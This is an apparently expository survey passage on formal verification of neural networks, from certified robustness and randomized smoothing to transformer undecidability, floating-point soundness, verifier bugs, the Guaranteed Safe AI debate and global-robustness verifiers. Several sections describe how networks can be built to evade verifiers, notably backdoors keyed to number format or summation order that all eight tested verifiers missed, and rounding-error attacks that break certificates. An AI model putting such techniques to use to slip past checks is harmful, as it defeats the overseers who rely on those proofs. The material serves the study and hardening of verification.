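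Certified training for this kind of robustness lowers accuracy because its penalty favours weights that give tight bounds over weights that fit the images best. The loss grows with the radius. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but standard accuracy falls to 57% at a radius of 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range. The verifier rarely times out at this radius, so the low certified accuracy is due much more to real weaknesses in the networks than to the verifier.

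### Randomized smoothing

Another kind of certificate needs no analysis of the weights. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p, which is greater than 1/2. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within the distance

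R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, because p cannot be calculated exactly for a large network and must be estimated from samples. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a lower confidence limit for p, which kept the chance of a false certificate at or below 0.1% per image.

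It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which can disagree with the original network. At (0.49, 0.5), the small network N outputs 0.99, so the input is not high. With noise of σ = 0.1, about 59% of the noisy copies are high, because this point lies near a corner of the region of inputs that are not high. The smoothed classifier therefore labels the input high, and this label is certified out to a distance of about 0.023.

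Since the method only has to run the network, it works on networks that were far too large for exact verification in 2019. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, measured over the whole image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by removing the noise with a separate image-generation model before classifying. In an image with 150,528 colour values, changing every value by one brightness level gives a distance of about 1.5, which is outside the certificate.

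Smoothing is still reasonable for someone willing to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each decision. It does not verify the original network, which is what the competition requires, and no team in 2026 describes using it. For networks too large for their exact methods, two of the tools include conformal prediction, another statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

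### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, a type of network whose distinctive component is attention. As Bollig defines it, an attention head compares the vector at one input position with the vectors at other positions by multiplying them. The softmax function, which uses exponentials and division, turns the resulting scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of another set of vectors.

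All of these quantities depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain numbers. Case splits also help less than they do with ReLUs, because no finite number of splits makes softmax linear.

The vision transformers in the competition are very small for this reason, with only two or three layers. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, the winner proved robustness for 123 of the 200 selected images and Vibecheck for 111. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a wrong claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

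Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether any input sequence makes such a network's output reach a given threshold. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. Each letter of an alphabet stands for a pair of strings of zeros and ones. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of letters makes the first strings, joined together, equal to the second strings, joined together. Bollig's construction stores the two joined strings as binary fractions a and b, and from them calculates

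(a + 1 − b) / 2,

which equals 1/2 exactly when a = b. An algorithm that could decide whether the network ever reaches this value could therefore also solve Post's problem. Further steps extend the result to outputs that must be at least, or strictly above, a threshold.

A similar limit applies to transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether any input makes a given transformer encoder, which reads a sequence and classifies it, return "accept". This problem is undecidable for a broad class of encoders, even if the number of bits in each calculation can grow only logarithmically with the input's length.

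These results assume inputs of unlimited length and numbers whose precision has no fixed limit. Real models run with a fixed number of bits, and the same work shows that the problem then becomes decidable. For encoders whose position signals repeat periodically, it lies in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. Verification is then possible in principle, but the known methods may take far too long. Bollig notes that few works address transformer verification, and that future research still has to find types of transformer for which useful properties are decidable.

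### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to a practical safety requirement for language. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier takes 30 numbers derived from that vector as input. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box containing the vectors of a set of generated rewordings, and the specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in that box.

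The winner proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. Neither result applies directly to sentences, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the much larger model that produces the vectors.

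Work on complete language models has reached GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the model's choice of next token, the word or part of a word that continues a text. The method calculates how quickly the scores of the 20 most likely tokens change with the input, then encloses the possible scores in a zonotope. If the top token has the highest score throughout the zonotope, the method certifies that choice.

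For changes of up to 0.002 around an input, the verifier certified 54% of 50 samples when it widened its error estimate by a factor of 1.5, and 40% with a factor of 2. The larger factor removed the false certificates seen in testing, and none turned up in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. This is good experimental support, but choosing the factor by testing does not make the verifier sound.

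Text length is a further difficulty. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) looks for certificates that hold for documents of any length. It studies recurrent models with two layers of 64 units, none of them pretrained. Some of these models have gates that use the input to determine how much of the memory to keep. For the gated models, neither intervals nor the zonotopes tested gave a certificate that held for every length, and it is an open question whether any method of fixed size could.

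A behavioural guarantee for a frontier model would have to cover far more than any of this. Suppose the requirement is that a model never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Someone would first have to define mathematically which texts count as such instructions. Nobody has yet done this, so a faster verifier alone would not be enough. The proof would also have to cover every prompt and every answer, including long answers in which each token depends on the ones before it. Even GPT-2, with about 50,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,024 tokens per prompt, has roughly 10^4,814 full-length prompts. The GPT-2 certificates cover one token at a time, in a tiny neighbourhood of one input. By 2025, the largest language models with public weights had about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as GPT-2.

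## What a valid proof leaves open

Once someone has verified a network, it is tempting to conclude that the system containing it is safe. That conclusion needs four more premises:

- The specification captures what people want from the system.
- The proof rests on a correct model of the network's surroundings.
- The deployed network computes the function that the proof is about.
- The verifier made no mistake.

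Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

### The specification

A driver-assistance system should detect pedestrians, but nobody can define mathematically which images contain one, so researchers verify substitute properties.

The usual substitute starts from a single picture. In an object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network divides each image into 13 by 13 cells and proposes five bounding boxes per cell. The specification requires that, for every small change to the pixels, at least one of these 845 boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winning tool proved this for 66 of 72 instances. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so it doesn't show that the network would detect a pedestrian in a different street.

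Another benchmark covers a continuous range of scenes by using a generator, a network that draws images. Given a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and its estimate must be close to the input distance. The proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw. The pair would still pass if the generator drew the vehicle too far away and the second network underestimated the distance by the same amount.

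Sentences raise the same difficulty. The sentence classifiers described earlier, one of which handles medical queries, come from the safeNLP benchmark. Its designers reworded each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase all of it. The specification covers the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the vectors of these rewordings.

Such a box contains much more than the rewordings. Suppose three rewordings have the two-dimensional vectors (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). The smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.9), which is far from all three. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a handful of rewordings can lie near very few of them. The box might contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the specification would require the wrong answer for that sentence.

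In some domains, though, the requirement is already a formula. In a power grid, for example, the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out, and every line, generator and voltage must stay within a fixed range. One benchmark contains networks that predict how to run a grid, and its specifications limit how far a prediction may break these rules. The winner proved 62 of the 69 instances and refuted six. But the designers acknowledge that the variations in electricity demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws. The requirement is more clear-cut for databases that use a network to predict where a record is stored, because the true position is known and the error can be measured exactly.

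Control engineers can even define safety for all time. Suppose every state in a set S is safe, and the controller always keeps the system in S once it is there. By induction, a system that starts in S stays safe forever. The cersyve benchmark tests whether verifiers can prove both conditions for sets that a neural network defines. The winning verifier proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six.

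These requirements all concern quantities that people already record as numbers. No comparable formula exists for what a picture shows or what a sentence means, so proofs about images and text apply to a substitute formula instead.

### The surroundings

The induction for S depends on equations that predict the system's next state, which are only a model of the real machine. Many specifications avoid this issue by considering the network alone. For example, the ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks each concern a single piece of advice. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and the aircraft's position depends on all its earlier advice. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right would satisfy this property while the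 aircraft flew almost straight.

A closed-loop analysis follows the network and the aircraft together over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis by working backwards from collisions:

1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so running the network was enough to find out what it would advise in each case.
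2. They started from every state in which the two aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart.
3. They calculated which states could have led there one second earlier, and kept those in which the network really would have given the necessary advice.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, which is where an encounter begins.

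The rounded system is safe if the search backward from every collision runs out of earlier states. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, it has found a path to a collision. A coarse grid can produce paths that exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found cases where the original system also collided. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the speed of the aircraft carrying it.

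The analysis assumed perfect sensors, another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, and a pilot who follows all advice exactly and immediately. The collisions are strong evidence that this early prototype is unsafe, because they occurred even under these favourable conditions. The safety proof for restricted speeds is weaker evidence of safety in practice, because real pilots react late and real aircraft turn.

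*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current closed-loop tools. Four tools took part in that year's friendly competition, which had 12 benchmarks. The tools generally work one time step at a time, calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next, which makes long periods difficult to verify.

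The benchmarks are therefore small. In one, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons drives a car behind another that suddenly slows down, and the tool has to show that the gap stays large enough for five seconds. The follower's initial speed can vary only between 30 and 30.2. The equations include air resistance but not wet roads or worn tyres. One of the four tools, immrax, also treats every controller as reacting continuously, although the benchmark controllers act only at fixed intervals, so its results concern slightly different systems.

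A model can be useful without being exact, because it can allow for a range of behaviour. One benchmark adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to a simple vehicle's acceleration. Another is based on a version of the collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and it lets a pilot who hears "clear of conflict" choose any of three accelerations. A proof then covers every error or choice the model allows. Only measurement, not a verifier, can show whether real vehicles and pilots stay within those limits.

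### The arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the standard 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right therefore gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Every neuron adds up many terms, and their order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes together.

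Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to proofs of robustness. They took images for which the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues had proved that no small change could alter the network's answer, and dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors made the network give a different answer.

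They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing the network's convolution layers, and found violations of the proven property in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded most often with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, finding violations for 32 of the 64 images.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so leaving a margin should help with ordinary networks, for example by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999. But they argue that a margin guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors. They built one that CROWN certified as robust and found inputs that broke the certificate under all five methods. Multiplying the outputs by ten million would make the tiny error look like a normal score.

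*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how much a deployed network can differ from the one in the proof. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not guarantee practical soundness, because the deployed network still rounds.

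Szász and colleagues' attack hides a detector in the network. A neuron that calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so its output reveals which format the computer is using. They connected such a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits so that it would give wrong answers in one format. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. They also built detectors for the order of summation. With the same library and the same type of processor, one of these networks scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

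All eight verifiers in the study missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. They also missed one that only a few orders of summation would trigger, although none of the eight computing environments tested triggered it.

These sabotaged networks show what an attacker could hide from a verifier, which matters to anyone who accepts networks from strangers. They do not show how often ordinary networks go wrong, but the verification competition gives some idea of that. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke a specification on one machine but not on another. The organisers calculated the results with and without a small tolerance, and only fifth and sixth place swapped in the ranking.

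The organisers still tightened the rules for 2026 because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the old tolerance could make a proof and a counterexample for the same instance both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and one that depends on the output tolerance can no longer overturn a proof. The fixed software environment makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but other software might give a different result.

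One way to make a proof hold for the deployed network is to fix every detail of the deployment. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network. Their result doesn't cover systems in which the order varies from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst possible order is computationally intractable in general.

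The other option is to use coarser numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's activations to multiples of some number s0 and its weights to multiples of s1. Every exact product is then a multiple of s0·s1, and so is every sum of products. If the computer's error is never more than E, and s0·s1 is greater than 2E, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. For example, if the spacing is 0.01, the error is below 0.004, and the computed value is 0.3137, the exact result must be 0.31. However, researchers know much less about how to train and verify such networks.

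### The verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted these "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
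| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled the tool's counterexamples. SobolBox bases its "proofs" on sampling, and its developer describes them as unsound. But the table probably misses some false proofs, because the organisers usually discover one only when another tool finds a counterexample.

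Two of the benchmarks are meant to expose such errors. One of them, SAT ReLU, encodes logical formulas as networks, using building blocks inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. Its designer generated 100 formulas, half of which can be true and half of which cannot, so the right answer for each network is known in advance.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) plants counterexamples in networks by training them to be wrong at a few chosen points but robustly right almost everywhere else. The usual searches miss these points, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. The original collection, with 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples, revealed bugs in the established verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 competition version had a counterexample, so any claim of proof probably pointed to a bug.

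Tests like these can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. A better safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-case proof that the small network N never exceeds 2.2, the verifier would list the cases and the inequalities to combine in each. The first case doubles x1 ≤ 1, and the second adds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier found the split. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a suitable combination exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so the same format works for larger ReLU networks.

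The difficulty is the size of the proofs, since a hard problem can need a very large number of cases. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shorten these proofs by removing facts that the verifier learned but did not need for its conclusion. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's own running time. The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal.

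A checked proof can still be about the wrong network. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a common file format and give the file to a verifier. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that the export can change what the network computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently. The proof would then be valid for the exported file but not for the network in use.

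TorchLean defines networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. Users can run a network, train it and prove things about it from a single definition. That definition can use exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so users can state precisely how the deployed arithmetic relates to the proof. Other verifiers can still do the hard searching, but Lean checks their results against this definition.

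TorchLean still relies on some assumptions. For speed, it can run calculations on graphics processors, using code that Lean has not verified. George and colleagues explicitly mark this code as outside the verified part, so users at least know what they are trusting.

### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could ever provide strong guarantees for advanced AI, and much of the disagreement concerns the first two premises. In the family of proposals called Guaranteed Safe AI, a world model predicts the consequences of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends this approach.

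One of these critics, Andrew Dickson, argues that such guarantees would apply only to a simplified model of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal methods to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools. Using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI-written, formally verified software could replace general AI systems. Such software would be less capable at the tasks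 machine learning does best, and anyone could turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by running it in a loop.

The point about size is right for proofs about a model's weights. It applies less to Guaranteed Safe AI, which can check what an AI system produces, such as a plan for controlling a machine. A plan can be short even if the model that wrote it is very large.

The objection about the world model is harder to answer. The reply is that the model has to be sound but not exact. It can leave the exact temperature unspecified as long as it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Guarantees can also be probabilistic, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. A sound but inexact world model is the same idea as an over-approximation of a network's outputs, but a verifier can derive the over-approximation from the network's weights,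 and there is no equivalent file from which to derive the behaviour of the world.

The reply's own example of a table-tennis robot illustrates the problem. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This worked well enough to beat most human players, but nobody has proved how large the simulation's errors can be. The proposed safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple, cautious controller when they diverge. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next few moments, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety.

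This is a good answer for machines with a safe fallback, such as a vehicle that can slow down and stop. It is much less convincing where an output does harm before a monitor can react. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could provably refuse to make any sequence on a fixed list, because that requirement is exact, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

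Supporters also expect AI to speed up building world models. There is some evidence that AI can help build verifiers, since Vibecheck's developers used an AI coding agent. World models are harder to test than verifiers. A verifier's counterexample can be checked by running the network, but an error in a world model may appear only when the system is in use.

The two sides disagree less than the talk's title suggests. The reply argues only that Guaranteed Safe AI deserves serious investment. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio, and would rather people put the effort of building a world model into threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

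## Guarantees over all inputs

Most of the classifier proofs described so far concern small changes to one picture or sentence. People who deploy a network usually want broader guarantees, because they do not know which inputs it will receive.

### Local and global robustness

Let f be a classifier with input domain D, and let class(f(x)) be the label it gives to x. Write |x − y| for the largest difference between x and y in any single coordinate. The classifier is locally robust at a chosen input x0, with tolerance ε, if

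for all x in D: |x − x0| ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x0)).

Global robustness makes the same demand of every pair of inputs:

for all x and y in D: |x − y| ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

A thousand local proofs usually leave most of the domain unverified. With ε = 0.05, each proof covers a box 0.1 wide in every coordinate. A hundred such boxes could cover the square of inputs to the small network N, but with five inputs between 0 and 1, a thousand boxes cover at most 1% of the domain, and with 561 inputs, at most one part in 10^558.

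Local proofs have statistical value. If the test images are a fair sample of the images the network will receive, the share that a verifier can certify is a good estimate of the share it could certify among new images. The estimate doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new image, and it is little help with unusual inputs or inputs that an attacker chooses.

Adding more boxes until they cover the whole domain would not work either, because some of the local properties would have to be false.

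### Why no useful classifier is globally robust

Suppose a classifier gives label A to input x and label B to input y, and the domain contains the line segment between them. If we divide the segment into steps no longer than ε, the label must change between the two ends of at least one step. Those two ends are within ε of each other but have different labels, which violates global robustness.

The argument works for every positive ε and any connected domain, because a chain of short steps can link any two inputs in such a domain. As Athavale and colleagues point out, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this definition.

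On N, the walk could go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in steps of 0.05 per coordinate. The output at (t, t) is 2t. At (0.5, 0.5) it is exactly 1, which is not high, and at (0.55, 0.55) it is 1.1, which is high.

The argument would not apply to a domain with gaps wider than ε, because the label could change across a gap. Digital images have no such gaps at the usual tolerances. Changing colour values one level at a time can turn any image into any other, so a tolerance of 1/255 already rules out every classifier that uses more than one label.

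Failing this test therefore does not indicate a bad network. A useful definition must allow the label to change somewhere but still rule out sudden jumps.

### Bounding the change in the output

One repair drops labels and looks at the output itself. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses this definition, in which a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust if

for all x and y in D: |x − y| ≤ ε implies |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ δ.

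If the network has several outputs, the definition applies to one of them at a time. It suits networks that output a quantity, such as a cruise controller, which should not accelerate the car very differently in two similar situations.

N outputs x1 + max(x1, x2) and meets this definition with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. If each input changes by at most 0.05, so does the larger of the two, and the output changes by at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55) changes the output by exactly 0.1, so no smaller δ works for this ε.

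Every ReLU network on a bounded domain satisfies the definition for some δ, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, each with a finite slope. Satisfying the definition is therefore useful only if δ is small enough.

The bound also implies that if N's output is above 1.1 or below 0.9, changing each input by up to 0.05 cannot alter the label.

### Ignoring changes at low confidence

The other repair keeps the labels but exempts inputs about which the network is unsure. Classifiers usually calculate one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores s1, s2 and so on into numbers that add up to 1:

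softmax of label i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ...).

The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. Athavale and colleagues compare two definitions, each with a confidence threshold τ:

- **Asymmetric:** if x and y are within ε of each other and the confidence at x is above τ, they have the same label.
- **Symmetric:** if x and y are within ε of each other and the confidence at both is above τ, they have the same label.

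Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, but after a few pixels change, it classifies the picture as a cat with 60% confidence. With τ = 80%, the network violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version makes sense if the user rejects every answer below 80% confidence, since the wrong answer would then do no harm. A network that meets the asymmetric version always meets the symmetric one for the same ε and τ, but the reverse is not always true.

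For example, if "high" gets the score N and "not high" gets a constant score of 1, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|N − 1|)), which depends only on how far N is from 1. The confidence exceeds 55% only when N is more than about 0.2 away from 1.

With ε = 0.05, the output can move by only 0.1, which is too little to move a confident input across the boundary, so both versions hold. With ε = 0.15, the output can move by 0.3. The input (0.625, 0.625) is high with 56% confidence and (0.475, 0.475) is not high with 51% confidence, so this pair violates the asymmetric version. The symmetric version still holds, because the output would have to move by more than 0.4 to switch between two confident answers.

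Both definitions hold trivially if the network never reaches the confidence threshold τ. N's output stays between 0 and 2, so its confidence never exceeds 73%. With τ = 75%, both definitions therefore hold for every ε but guarantee nothing. Dividing both scores by 1,000 would leave every label unchanged but keep the confidence below 51%, so N would pass at almost any threshold. Such a guarantee is of little use unless the network reaches the threshold on the inputs that matter. It also doesn't show that the network is accurate, since one that confidently labels every input a dog would pass.

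### Why comparing two runs costs more

A violation of global robustness is a pair of inputs, and the simplest way to search for one is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network. This doubles the number of inputs and unstable neurons, so if one copy has n unstable neurons, the pair has up to 4^n combinations of phases instead of 2^n. The input region is also much larger than in a local problem, which makes more neurons unstable.

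Bounds are also looser when two runs are compared. The standard zonotope for N bounds its output between 0 and 2.5. Applying this bound to each run separately allows the two outputs to differ by up to 2.5, even if both runs receive the same input. Verifiers get much better results by tracking the difference between the runs from layer to layer.

Let Δ in front of a quantity mean its value in one run minus its value in the other. Constants cancel, and differences pass through the same weights as the values themselves. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the weighted sums in N. If Δx1 and Δx2 both lie between −0.05 and 0.05, then

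Δz1 = Δx1 + Δx2
Δz2 = Δx1 − Δx2

and both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The neuron h1 is stable, so Δh1 = Δz1. The neuron h2 is unstable, but a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so Δh2 lies between 0 and Δz2. Two parallel lines enclose all the possibilities:

0.5·Δz2 − 0.05 ≤ Δh2 ≤ 0.5·Δz2 + 0.05.

Adding the two neurons gives

ΔN ≤ 1.5·Δx1 + 0.5·Δx2 + 0.05 ≤ 0.15.

The same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.15. This is far tighter than 2.5, though still looser than the true limit of 0.1.

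### Differential zonotopes

The verifier can apply this idea with differential zonotopes, computing three zonotopes together, one for each run and one for the difference between the runs. An earlier tool used them to compare two networks on the same input. Athavale and colleagues adapted them in a verifier called TwoSafe, which compares one network's runs on two inputs.

The adaptation depends on how the verifier describes a pair of nearby inputs. In TwoSafe, both start from a shared point, and each then moves independently by up to ε/2. For x1 in N with ε = 0.05, this gives

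run 1: x1 = 0.5 + 0.475·p + 0.025·a
run 2: x1 = 0.5 + 0.475·p + 0.025·b
difference: Δx1 = 0.025·a − 0.025·b

where p, a and b each range from −1 to 1. These formulas produce every pair of values between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.05 apart, and no others. Simpler descriptions fail. If the runs shared all their variables, their inputs would always be equal, and the proof would miss every pair that matters. If they shared none, their inputs could be a full 1 apart.

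To check the property, TwoSafe replaces softmax with the simpler condition that the top score leads every other score by more than ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Confidence above τ implies this lead. For each pair of different labels, a linear program searches for outputs in which the first label has this lead in the first run and the second label wins in the second run. In the symmetric version, the second label also needs this lead. If no pair has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe runs the network to check whether the counterexample is real, and splits the problem if it is not.

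TwoSafe splits the range of p rather than the range of x1, because cutting x1 at 0.5 and treating the halves separately would lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which have one member in each half. When p is split, one part covers x1 from 0 to 0.525 and the other from 0.475 to 1. The overlap is just wide enough that every pair lies entirely within at least one part.

An earlier verifier that put two copies of a network side by side handled at most 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, allowing two hours per question. One predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam, one classifies particles at CERN, and one is an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs. The fourth uses 561 readings from wearable sensors to recognise activities such as walking or standing. The table shows selected results.

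| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
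| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7 s |

The strongest result is for the activity network. It covers the full range of every sensor, from −1 to 1, and allows all 561 readings to change at once by up to 1/200 of that range. If the network is more than 90% confident both before and after such a change, its answer stays the same. This is false at a threshold of 60%, and TwoSafe's counterexample also disproves the asymmetric version.

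TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its proofs about this network. This may be partly because the network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. Other networks with 500 ReLUs could be harder to verify.

The ACAS Xu results are weaker. They cover only part of the input domain, in which three of the five inputs stay within bands at most 0.08 wide. In a quick check, TwoSafe found no input there that reaches the required confidence, so the proofs may hold only because the property applies to no input in that region. The proofs also took a lot of computation. The one at 60% confidence needed 168,798 splits, compared with 2,838 at 99%, where the property applies to fewer inputs.

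### Branching on differences

Splitting can improve the bound of 0.15 on N. SABRE, the verifier introduced in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits on the sign of the difference between the two runs at some neuron. For N, it would split on the sign of Δz2.

- **Δz2 ≥ 0.** Then Δh2 lies between 0 and Δz2, so ΔN lies between Δx1 + Δx2 and 2·Δx1.
- **Δz2 ≤ 0.** Then Δh2 lies between Δz2 and 0, so ΔN lies between 2·Δx1 and Δx1 + Δx2.

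Both expressions stay between −0.1 and 0.1, so a single split proves the exact limit. Ordinary branch and bound would split on the phase of h2 in each run, which can take up to four cases.

SABRE gives up completeness for this advantage. The sign of Δz2 limits Δh2 to a range but does not determine its value. That range happened to be enough for N, but in a larger network SABRE could split on every difference and still have a gap between its bounds and the true values. Splitting on individual neurons would eventually close the gap.

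SABRE's developers tested it on 817 (ε, δ) problems. They first ran RaVeN, an existing method that bounds differences without splitting, on every problem, and then ran SABRE on those that RaVeN could not settle. For comparison, the last column gives the better result of two methods that split on individual neurons.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Settled by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by individual splits |
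|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
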